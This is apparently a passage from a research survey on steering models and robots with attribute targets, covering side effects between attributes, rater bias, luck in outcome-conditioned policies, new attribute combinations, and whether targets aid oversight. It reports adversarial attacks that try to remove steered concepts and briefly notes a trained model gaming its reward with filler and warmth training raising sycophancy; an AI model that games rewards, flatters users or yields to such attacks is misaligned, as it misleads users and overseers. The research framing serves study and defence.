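A model trained on examples learns which attributes usually occur together. The human ratings in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 show how much these patterns can vary between datasets. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
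|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, an answer one standard deviation less verbose than average was about 0.25 points less helpful on the scale from 0 to 4. A model that imitates these answers and is asked only to be less verbose will probably become a little less helpful too. In HelpSteer2, the same reduction in verbosity went with a drop of only about 0.08 points. This difference comes from the datasets, which had different answers, prompts and rating procedures, rather than from verbosity itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that length swayed the later annotators less. Another possibility is that HelpSteer's answers, which were a third as long, more often lacked something that extra words would have supplied.

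The owner of the household assistant might care more about humour. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between humour and quality in the Open Assistant ratings. If the model copied this pattern, raising the humour target would also make its answers slightly worse.

Correlations like these don't prove that the data causes the side effects. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this by deliberately linking unrelated habits. They trained two language models on documents about fictional characters who each had two such habits. One character, Ducky, explained science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. Training on the documents alone changed the models' behaviour little or not at all. The team then trained the models on 1,000 answers in the duck style, none of which discouraged friendships, and the models began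 telling users to let their friendships drift away.

Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, as judged by another model. It never appeared in models trained without the documents. Training on a similar habit that the documents didn't mention produced the second habit in at most 10% of answers, so the effect didn't come from extra training in general. For one of the models, just prompting for the first habit produced the second in 45% to 56% of answers, which is close to what happens when a user asks for an attribute.

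The connections could also form a chain. When further documents linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. No document mentioned the duck style and whisky together, so a developer could not have found this connection by searching the data for documents containing both.

Ordinary data rarely concentrates these pairings as Hahm and colleagues did, so their percentages don't predict how strong side effects will be elsewhere. But accidental patterns do affect commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found unintended behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, such as rejecting true facts when a question had a particular format. They attribute many of these behaviours to separate batches of training data, in which a format or phrasing happened to accompany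 a certain kind of content.

### Raters who let one quality colour another

The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness may reflect a real relationship, since a wrong answer seldom helps. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy mattered more once nearly all the answers were coherent. But the same annotator rated both attributes, and may have marked a generally pleasing answer as correct without checking it. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike in 1920 and defines it as an overall impression influencing judgments of individual attributes, even when there is good evidence that the attributes are independent.

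Agreement between HelpSteer2's raters, which was about 0.79 for both attributes after filtering, allows a rough check. If that is the reliability of one person's rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. Two attributes with unrelated rating errors could then correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the attributes themselves were perfectly correlated. The reported correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that raters who misjudged one attribute tended to misjudge the other in the same direction. Either a halo effect or misreading the answer would cause this.

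Style can also affect how people judge content. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is made confidently, and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. An attribute model trained on such ratings would learn a correctness scale that partly measures confidence, so a user who raised the correctness target would get more assertive prose.

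Language models don't necessarily separate attributes better than human raters do. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), human scores for the coherence and consistency of summaries had a correlation of 0.315, compared with 0.979 for GPT-4's scores when it rated several attributes in one response. GPT-4 is an old model, but several of the steerable language models from 2024 were trained on its ratings.

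A better check would change one quality of a response and hold the others fixed. If annotators rated a response as more correct when it stated the same facts in a more confident tone, that would show a halo effect. Developers could also assign each attribute to a different group of raters, so that no rater's judgment of one attribute could affect the score for another.

### What correlation can't explain

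Side effects are often asymmetrical, so they don't simply copy correlations, which are the same in both directions. In Cho and colleagues' tests, asking for an "expert" answer made it seem more efficient than the plain answer 66% of the time, but asking for an "efficient" answer made it seem more expert only 34.6% of the time. An expert may well get to the point, but someone writing in a hurry leaves out what makes an answer expert.

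Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found the same asymmetry inside three open models. They measured how steering a model's internal activations towards one behaviour changed each of 67 behaviours, and found significant effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs. Where both behaviours in a pair significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

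One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. In ordinary text from the same models, the strongest pattern accounted for only about 10%. Steering therefore creates or greatly strengthens connections between attributes. However, a language model produced all the scores, and blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the connection between any particular pair of attributes.

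### Attempts to reduce side effects

Chang and colleagues tried more detailed prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model specific editing instructions and no longer telling it to change nothing else lowered miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

Explicitly asking for the attribute that suffers can restore it, but can also weaken the attribute originally requested. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 for answers that were expert as well as concise, its win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 71%. Its win rate for conciseness fell from 81% to 48%, so the answers were no more concise than those written without any style instruction. Some pairs were easier to combine. Asking Qwen3 to be both polite and efficient improved both qualities compared with asking for politeness alone.

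Drawing many answers and keeping the one closest to the target works better. With four attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first attempt. Chang and colleagues went up to 128 attempts, and each doubling lowered the error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a reliable measure, because choosing among 128 answers with an attribute model would favour those the model scores too highly, as with AlignDiff's plans.

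Reinforcement learning can make the better rewrites more common. Chang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on only difficulty and formality, using requests to change one and keep the other the same. The table shows averages for 1,024 requests on unfamiliar texts. These averages aren't comparable with the earlier medians because they come from an easier test.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
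|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error reduced it by 60%, nearly all because the model learned to move texts the right distance. Orthogonality didn't fall. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table assigns that figure to best-of-128 sampling.) This comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the original model kept its orthogonality low by changing the texts very little. The original returned 13% of them unchanged, which the trained model no longer did.

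Rewarding only one part of the error made the other part worse because the reward did not depend on it. For a request to move a text from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.4), where the coordinates are difficulty and formality, a reward for low miscalibration gives (0.7, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.9) the same score, so formality can drift upwards without lowering the reward. A reward for low orthogonality gives (0.4, 0.4), (0.7, 0.4) and (1.0, 0.4) the same score because formality is right in all three, so it does not train the model to stop at the requested difficulty. The model trained on this second reward had a miscalibration of 1.463, which was worse than if it had left every text unchanged.

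Chang and colleagues also report that the trained model controls the two attributes more independently. After training, orthogonality (lower is better) rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that followed the usual correlation and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that went against it. The gap between them almost disappeared, but mainly because the easier requests got worse.

The trained model also learned to satisfy the formulas in ways that a person might not like. When asked to make a celebrity news story much more informal, it filled the text with "like", "totally" and "you know". The formality score fell, but the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which added 3.9 grades to the reading difficulty. Shorter words lowered the difficulty by only 1.2 grades, so the text ended up 2.7 grades harder. A human editor could have made the story informal without adding filler or making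 it harder to read.

Predicting side effects would be useful even if developers can't prevent them. Ong and colleagues trained a predictor on unsteered text and used it to forecast which behaviours a push would strengthen or weaken. For the largest predicted effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A developer could check those behaviours before using the push.

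### When the user wants the side effect

Someone who asks for a more formal letter probably expects longer words and fewer contractions. If the model kept the reading difficulty the same, the letter might sound stranger than if it let the difficulty rise. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that calling an effect "unintended" is subjective. In their example, a more concise answer sounds less expert, but a user who wants a quick answer may not mind.

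Chang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by telling the model to change nothing else, so any other change in their main test went against the request. But most people don't add that instruction. If the user in the first example had no preference about formality, the only error in the result of (0.6, 0.7) would be 0.1 in difficulty, and its orthogonality of 0.71 would reflect a change in formality that the user had left to the model.

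For each attribute, a user may want a particular value, may want the current value kept, or may not care, and a steering interface could let users distinguish these cases. AlignDiff's mask lets a user either set a target for an attribute or leave it unspecified, and a user could keep an attribute as it is by entering its current value as the target. Many sliders have no way to express indifference, so an untouched slider could mean either "leave this alone" or "do whatever suits".

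Users' indifference to changes in other attributes also has limits, which they may not think to state. Hahm and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic. A person who raises the warmth target would probably accept longer sentences, but not an assistant that agrees with their mistakes. Developers would have to hold honesty fixed by default, because few users would know that asking for warmth could make the assistant less honest.

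## Do targets work in combinations absent from training?

Suppose the household robot's training data contains slow walks, some soft and some heavy, and fast walks that are all heavy. Its owner can make an unfamiliar request in three ways:

- The owner asks for a value between those in the data, such as a medium speed.
- The owner asks for a new pairing of values that the data contains only separately, such as a fast, soft walk.
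- The owner asks for something out of reach, either because it lies beyond every recorded walk or because those legs can't do it.

A network can fail even on a seemingly easy request, such as medium speed, if it memorises the exact targets in its training data. In their simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, and it overfitted to the target values until they added random noise of 0.2 to the standardised scores. AlignDiff has a different weakness because it gives each band of an attribute's range its own learned vector. If no recorded clip falls in a band, that band's vector is not trained.

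Some combinations of targets are impossible, however much data the developers collect. Half-metre steps at two per second give a speed of 1 metre per second, so an agent cannot take those steps and also move at 1.5 metres per second. Other requests may be possible but fall outside the range of the training data. Guan and colleagues' agents often failed near the extremes of that range, so requests beyond it are even riskier. AlignDiff reduces any target above 1 to 1 before it reaches the network, so a request for 1.3 produces the same walk as a request for 1, without any warning to the user.

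A good agent would tell the user before acting if it could not meet the target. AlignDiff already scores its candidate plans, so if the best plan misses the target by 0.3, it could report the gap and name the attribute that falls short. It could also offer a choice, such as a fast walk of moderate softness or a slower one that is fully soft. Picking the nearest reachable point without asking is worse, because which point is nearest depends on how the attributes are scaled relative to each other. If there is no time to ask, the agent should stay close to behaviour that developers have tested, and give up style before safety. A small predicted error does not justify confidence far outside the training data, because the attribute model was not trained on human judgments there either.

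### When luck produced the outcome

SteerLM, Torne and colleagues' robot policy and the reward-conditioned policies of 2019 all learn what an agent did in recorded cases where the outcome was X, then do the same when a user asks for X. This can fail if the outcome depended partly on luck.

Suppose an agent can gamble, which gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, or take a safe action that always gives 5. The training data contains 1,000 choices, half of them gambles. About 50 of the gambles gave 10 and 450 gave 0. Only gambles ever gave 10, so a policy asked for 10 always gambles, and it averages 0.1 × 10 = 1. More data won't help, because every recorded 10 would still come from a gamble. The 450 failed gambles don't discourage gambling either, because in training they are examples of how to get 0.

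Asking for 5 solves the problem here, but sometimes no request does. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two gambles that each pay 1 or nothing. In round numbers, the good gamble wins nine times in ten and the bad one wins one time in ten. The data contain 10 choices of the good gamble and 90 of the bad one, so each wins 9 times. A policy asked for 1 therefore picks each gamble half the time and averages 0.5, although always picking the good one would average 0.9. The only other outcome in the data is 0, so the user has nothing better to request.

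Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that such a policy comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- Coverage: from every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with a probability of at least α.
- Near determinism: an action has an unexpected result with a probability of at most ε.
- Consistency: the agent subtracts each reward it earns from the amount still requested.

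If an episode lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The limit can be applied to the first gamble by dividing the payments by 10, which makes the request 1. Then ε is 0.1, α is 50/1,000 = 0.05 and H is 1, so the limit is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. The actual shortfall is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The shortfall cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 2.2 provides no guarantee. If ε were 0, the limit would be 0, and the policy would deliver any return with some coverage in the data.

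The formula assumes unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly. With limited data, poor coverage can be a serious problem even when outcomes don't depend on luck. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a policy needs about ten times as many recorded episodes for every two steps added to the task, because long runs of good choices are rare in the data. Methods that learn the value of each action separately avoid this problem, since they don't need data containing a whole good episode. They can also join the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another, which outcome-conditioned policies can't do in general.

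Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an exact condition for when a goal found in the data is reliably achievable. Knowing that an episode ended in the goal must not change the odds of what the environment does next:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, outcome = goal)

The gamble violates this condition. It wins 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time in episodes that paid 10.

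Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, corrects the labels. It sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group gives no information about the environment's luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the first example, all the gambles would be labeled 1 and all the safe actions 5, so a request for 5 would lead to the safe action and no episode would be labeled 10. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning on three games, with scores scaled so that the best possible average was 1. ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 on a small gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

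### From rewards to attributes

Paster and colleagues state their condition for any property of a trajectory, so it applies to attributes. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes return conditioning for a vector of returns, which has the same form as a target vector.

Luck can affect an attribute score much as it affects a reward. Suppose people judge softness by sound, and the robot can't sense whether it is walking on carpet or bare boards. Many of the quietest recorded walks will be ordinary walks that happened to be on carpet. A robot asked for a very soft walk will copy them, and on boards it will be loud. Judging softness by how the feet land would avoid this, because the robot controls its feet.

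The usual tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Paster and colleagues point out that walking tasks in MuJoCo, a popular physics simulator, involve almost no chance, and AlignDiff's hopper and walker run in MuJoCo too. A verbosity target for a single answer is also fairly safe, because the language model writes every word of the answer. A target for how pleased the user will be is riskier, since some users are easier to please than others.

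The coverage condition is harder to extend to vector targets. For a vector, α is the probability that a recorded behaviour has all the requested values at once. If three attributes each have five equally common levels and vary independently, α is 1/125. If the requested combination is absent from the data, α is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Any success then depends on what the network infers from related examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a sufficiently simple and structured network can use low-return episodes to learn about high-return ones.

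Consistency may not carry over either. An agent can subtract the reward it has earned so far from its target, but a transformer that scores a whole clip for humanness doesn't measure how much humanness the rest of the clip needs. AlignDiff uses the same target values each time it plans, which suits a steady walk better than an attribute that depends on how a movement ends.

### New pairings on a simulated robot

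The best robot evidence on new combinations comes from Torne and colleagues, who trained a simulated robot to place a square nut on one of two pegs. The 200 demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Annotators compared 100 pairs of attempts on two attributes, speed and choice of peg. The team then asked for fast placements on the right peg.

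The table compares the policy with weighted regression (the alternative with the highest throughput) and with a version trained on the same number of overall preferences. Judging by the other two columns, throughput is roughly the number of successes per 300 simulation steps.

| Method | Success rate | Steps to success | Throughput |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted regression | 90% | 334 | 0.83 |
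| Overall preferences | 95% | 392 | 0.73 |
| Separate attributes | 100% | 253 | 1.19 |

(The paper's main results give 0.83 for weighted regression, while its more detailed breakdown gives 0.81.) Most of the advantage comes from speed. When the team asked the same policy for fast placements on the left peg, a combination found in the demonstrations, it took 242 steps, so the new combination was only about 4% slower.

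The robot clearly succeeded, but on an easy version of the problem. One of the four pairings was missing from training, and the two pegs presumably require similar movements until near the end. If the team also retrained the policy on the robot's own attempts here, a fairly fast placement on the right peg in an early round could have become a training example for a later one. The result would then show that the robot can find and keep a new pairing, which is still useful to a developer, but it would not show that the robot managed the pairing without any examples.

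Dong and colleagues looked for behaviour in AlignDiff's walker that was absent from the recorded data. They requested many values of speed and torso height, measured the actual speed and height in the simulator, and plotted the results beside those from the recorded data. The recorded data had gaps, which the paper calls "disconnected regions", and AlignDiff's behaviour filled them.

The plots show each attribute separately, so they are mainly evidence that the walker can produce values between those in the data. A walk at a speed absent from the data may still combine speed and height in an ordinary way. In a related test, the team changed both targets three times during an 800-step walk, for example from a speed of 0.5 and a height of 0.8 to 0.75 and 0.4. AlignDiff followed the changes quickly and accurately, while the other methods drifted from the targets. The test shows control over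 two attributes at once, but the team didn't set out to choose pairs absent from the data.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on combinations absent from training, while ensuring that each individual value had appeared there. Success on these new combinations depended more on the number of distinct combinations in the training data than on the total number of images. For the household robot, this suggests recording a few examples each of many kinds of walk rather than thousands of a few kinds.

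The form of the request can also matter. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a diffusion transformer scored 98.4% on unseen combinations when given explicit attribute values, 65.6% when given descriptions in words, and 47.3% when the descriptions left some attributes out. Words lose information, since many different sizes become "large". But explicit values aren't sufficient, because a model that generates images from discrete tokens scored about 39% with either values or full descriptions. AlignDiff also uses a diffusion transformer and explicit values, which may help explain its good results, though images are a different domain.

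### Held-out combinations in text

*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CompMCTG, a benchmark for new combinations of attributes. It uses four collections of reviews, covering shopping, restaurants and a mixture of films, tablets, cars and hotels. The smallest has two attributes and eight combinations, and the largest has four attributes and 40 combinations. The attributes are categories, such as positive or negative sentiment and past or present tense, so the benchmark does not test values between those in the data.

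It withholds combinations in three ways, always keeping every single value in the training set:

- Hold-Out removes one combination, trains on the rest, and repeats this for every combination.
- Attribute Compound Divergence (ACD) withholds half the combinations. It chooses the split so that the pairs of values common in one half are as rare as possible in the other.
- Few-Shot keeps only as many combinations as it needs to show each value at least once.

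The table gives accuracy averaged over the four collections, first on combinations seen in training and then on withheld ones. Trained classifiers checked whether each text had the requested attributes.

| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CTRL | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Contrastive Prefix | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| Distribution Lens | 84.8% → 55.6% | 85.5% → 49.5% | 87.8% → 51.5% |
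| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

CTRL, the control-code method from 2019, loses about 4 points of accuracy when one combination is missing from training and 12 when most are. Contrastive Prefix, which learns a short internal prefix for each attribute value, does better than CTRL when one combination is missing and worse when most are. Both train on texts labelled with all their attributes. Distribution Lens learns each attribute separately and then looks for internal representations that satisfy several at once. It is the most accurate of the four methods on familiar combinations, but loses 29 points when one is missing.

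These percentages are averages over the attributes in a request, so they are higher than the share of texts that satisfy the whole request. If a method gets each of four attributes right in 70% of texts, and its errors are independent, only 24% of its texts get all four right.

The result also depends on which combinations are withheld. On one of the restaurant collections, CTRL's relative drop in accuracy was close to zero when Zhong and colleagues split the combinations in half at random, but 5.65% under ACD. A developer who tests a few random combinations could easily miss the problem.

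Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Meta-MCTG, rehearses new combinations during training. Suppose a batch contains positive texts about sport in the past tense and negative texts about films in the present tense. The program makes a trial update of the model on this batch. It then measures how well the trial version handles a second batch that recombines the same values, such as positive texts about films in the past tense. The real update reduces both losses:

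total loss = loss on the first batch + λ × loss of the trial version on the recombined batch

Here λ sets the weight given to the rehearsal. An update that helps only with the exact combinations in the first batch now carries a penalty.

Meta-MCTG raised accuracy on withheld combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest gain was 3.64 points, and the average was about 0.9. It can't help in the Few-Shot setting, where CTRL and Contrastive Prefix lose the most accuracy, because the training data there is too sparse to form recombined batches.

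The ChatGPT results, like those Zhong and colleagues report for Llama 2, come from models now several generations old. Current assistants can surely write a negative hotel review in the past tense. The benchmark is more useful as evidence about the effects of training data. A model that learns its controls from a few combinations of attributes tends to tie those attributes together, and the same could happen with softness and speed.

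### Steering several attributes at once

In activation steering, a program can add the pushes for two attributes together without any example that has both, but in practice the pushes interfere with each other. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) measured this interference in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They tested 126 pairs, combining nine output languages with 14 behaviours such as being funny or serious, on nine models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters.

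Their method keeps the direction of each push fixed and trains a small gate to set its strength from the model's current activations h. With one gate per attribute and layer, the update is

h′ = h + Σ<sub>i</sub> (w<sub>i</sub> · h + b<sub>i</sub>) × d<sub>i</sub>

where d<sub>i</sub> is the direction for attribute i, and w<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are learned. The score combines success on both attributes with relevance, using a mean that falls sharply if any one of them is low. Automatic classifiers and language models did the scoring.

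| Method | Average score on pairs |
|---|---:|
| Gates trained together on each pair | 82.5 |
| Written instruction | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately, then combined | 64.8 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 |

The gates behind the headline result of 82.5 were trained on texts that had both attributes, so the pairs weren't new to them. Only the separately trained gates test new pairings. They beat written instructions on single attributes in seven of the nine models, but on pairs they scored almost eight points lower than the instructions. Each gate had learned to respond to activations that no other push had altered, but in a combined run, other pushes altered the activations it received.

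*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents K-Steering, which trains one classifier to recognise all the attributes from the model's activations. To steer towards several attributes, the program calculates which small change in the activations would most raise the classifier's scores for all of them, and makes that change instead of adding a separate push for each attribute. The calculation can account for interactions between attributes. GPT-4o-mini compiled the two datasets, one with six tones of voice and one with ten debating styles.

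The effect shrinks as attributes are added. For the debating styles, steering Llama 3.2 3B raised the average probability of a requested style by 0.56 when one style was requested, 0.25 when two were and 0.09 when three were. Part of this decline occurs because the probabilities of all ten styles add up to 1, so two styles can average at most 0.5 and three at most 0.33. This limit roughly accounts for the fall from one style to two, but only for part of the fall from two to three.

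By this measure, K-Steering mostly beat simple averaging of pushes. A language-model judge picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of 15 selected comparisons, but in only two of the five that involved three attributes. In the other three, it picked simple averaging. Oozeer and colleagues stopped at three attributes because the number of combinations grows quickly.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, also use gates, but theirs set the strength of each push separately for each word. Their method, MAT-Steer, trains the pushes to be nearly perpendicular so that they don't cancel out, and to leave alone activations that already look right. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias together raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity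 test, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. The examples for each attribute came from a separate dataset, so training didn't need texts labelled for all three. Each test measured only one attribute, so the results don't show how often a single answer was truthful, non-toxic and unbiased at once.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered towards high values of HelpSteer's five attributes, with GPT-4o as the judge. MAT-Steer beat the strongest rival steering method in 55.8% of comparisons. An answer won if its average score was higher, so a gain in verbosity could make up for a loss in correctness. This is a sensible test of general improvement, but someone who wants a correct, short answer needs correctness to go up and verbosity to go down.

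Combining attributes also weakens trained controls. In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026), models trained to control sentiment and topic together controlled each one less well than models trained for it alone. *C3TG* (2025) has classifiers for 17 attributes and penalizes conflicts between them. But it uses only the classifiers that a request needs, so it doesn't necessarily control all 17 at once.

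### How far two to four attributes reach

Ten attributes with five levels each make 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 combinations. CompMCTG's largest collection has 40, and Gurgurov and colleagues tested 126 pairs and 108 triples. No dataset of human judgments will cover all of the possible combinations, so these small experiments are useful only if we can predict how large combinations behave from how small ones do.

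There is some reason to hope that targets work in combinations absent from training. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 pairings. A single recorded walk contains 45 of them. If attributes interfered with each other only in pairs, a few hundred well-chosen walks could include every pairing, and developers could test them all.

Testing attributes in pairs can miss failures that appear when three are requested together. Speed is step length times step rate, so a robot may manage any two requested values by adjusting the third, but most requests for all three are impossible. Averages can also hide difficult cases. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that, in image recognition, some pairings of attributes were much harder than others, and some were hard across several datasets.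 Errors also accumulate as attributes are added. If a policy gets each attribute right 90% of the time, independently, it satisfies 73% of requests with three attributes and 35% with ten.

How much this matters depends on how many attributes users want to set. The owner who wants a soft walk with small steps has set two and may not care about the other eight. A mask like AlignDiff's lets the owner leave those eight open, so the request is one of 1,125 possible pairs of targets instead of one of nearly ten million full combinations, and the experiments on pairs are directly relevant to it. If the interface has ten sliders and no way to leave any of them open, the owner has to set all ten attributes, and none of these experiments covers requests of that size.

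## Do targets help people oversee an agent as it runs?

If the household robot ignores its softness setting one night, somebody wakes up. That is a failure of customisation, and the owner can live with it. Oversight means keeping an agent from doing harm and noticing when it starts to. A target has to meet five requirements to be useful for that:

- Coverage: the harmful property is one of the attributes.
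- Speed: a new target takes effect before the harm is done.
- Resistance: the target holds when the surrounding text or the agent's own reward pushes the other way.
- Checking: someone can find out whether it held.
- Authority: only people with permission can change it.

### Hazards that nobody named

Attribute targets let a user limit only the behavior that the attributes describe. A softness target, for example, can't stop a robot from leaving a knife on the stairs. AlignDiff's walker has five attributes, and a user can limit only those. Policy shaping has the same restriction, because Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers only for violations listed beforehand.

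A longer list of signals helps because, as Castillo and colleagues point out, a team that picks a few for pretraining and later needs another has to restart the training run. They therefore gave Mancelle-3B, their steerable language model, a vocabulary of 844 signals. An operator can also describe a property in a sentence, which a small trained network translates into a mixture of these signals. For properties the network hadn't trained on, the mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to one fitted from examples (1 is a perfect match).

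*Nautilus Compass* (2026) instead uses a monitor that compares each prompt with reference examples. Users can write their own examples for problems the vendor didn't consider important, but with either system, someone still has to think of the hazard first.

### How quickly a change takes effect

In the 800-step walk described earlier, Dong and colleagues changed the walker's targets every 200 steps, and AlignDiff tracked the changes. The last change most resembles an overseer's correction because it cut the requested speed from 0.875 to 0.3875 and required the robot to crouch at the same time. At the frame rate of the clips shown to crowd workers, 200 steps last just under seven seconds.

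However, the test counts steps in a simulator, which can pause while the network plans, whereas a real robot would keep moving or falling. AlignDiff is slow to plan, needing 10 rounds of noise removal per plan for the walker and 20 for the humanoid.

With stronger guidance, AlignDiff switched between attributes faster but was more likely to plan movements that the robot couldn't carry out. This tradeoff is a problem in an emergency, when an operator wants both a fast change and a plan that works.

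Dong and colleagues also had a person steer the walker through two tasks it had not been trained on, crossing gaps and avoiding obstacles. The instructor adjusted the robot's speed, torso height and stride as it moved, and it got past the gaps and obstacles. This is the closest the AlignDiff experiments come to live supervision. But the team shows only selected moments and reports no success rate, and the instructor never had to correct a robot that had started to do something dangerous.

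In a chat assistant, a new setting usually takes effect with the next answer. OpenAI says that changing ChatGPT's personality affects existing conversations as well as new ones. An agent that works for an hour between messages is harder to correct, because a new setting has no effect until the software passes it to the model.

### Holding a target against the text

Ordinary use can push a model away from its settings. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in language models' internal signals that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default persona. It also found that some natural conversations moved models away from that persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long coding sessions. One of its tests needs no judge because it only checks whether the model still follows a simple rule about its output.

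Castillo and colleagues, who blame such failures on instructions sharing an input with everything else, illustrate the problem with a model trained on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the source of a passage, the model predicts the next word by weighing both possibilities:

P(word | text) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(word | text, f) × P(f | text)

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.001 in Wikipedia's style and 0.05 in Reddit's. If the text so far suggests a 10% chance of Reddit, the word's probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.006. A few chatty sentences might raise the chance of Reddit to 90% and the word's probability to about 0.045. Whoever writes the text therefore controls the style. If the style f is instead a separate input fixed at Wikipedia, it no longer has to be inferred from the text, and the word's probability stays near 0.001. The text can still affect how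 likely the word is within that style, so a separate input reduces the text's influence without removing it.

Mancelle-3B has such an input. Its network has two halves, an encoder that reads only control signals and a decoder that uses the encoder's output as it generates text. No information passes from the decoder to the encoder, so text in a prompt cannot change the encoder's representation of the signals.

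The signals come from a model's internal features, not from human ratings. Castillo and colleagues ran the training text through another language model, Gemma 3 4B, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which features had a clear meaning. The team then grouped 7,208 of them into the 844 signals. For each passage, the input marks some signals as present and others as absent, and leaves the rest unspecified, much as AlignDiff's mask does.

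To keep the model from ignoring the signals, Castillo and colleagues calculated them from the passage it was about to predict, so the signals contained information that the earlier text lacked. The researchers also spliced passages together, which made the earlier text a poorer guide to what came next.

When nobody is steering, the decoder predicts the signals for the next passage itself. To steer, a program mixes these predictions with the requested signals in a proportion the user sets. The separation is incomplete because the predictions depend on the text. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to manipulate the predictions, but expect this to require access to the model's internals.

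The team steered Mancelle-3B and several models of similar size towards 50 concepts. Automated attackers added material to each request to remove the concept from the answer. One attacker revised its wording based on the answers, and another was trained with reinforcement learning. A stronger attacker used the model's internals to optimise numerical inputs that no user could type.

The table compares Mancelle-3B with Pythia, an older open model that the team trained further on the same steered conversations. The percentages show how much of the concept's original strength remained, as scored by a language model. The last column gives the range over two versions of the strongest attack.

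| Model and form of the target | Revised wording | Concepts lost to the trained attacker | Optimised inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mancelle-3B, signals fitted from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Mancelle-3B, signals from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia, written instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style list of levels | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

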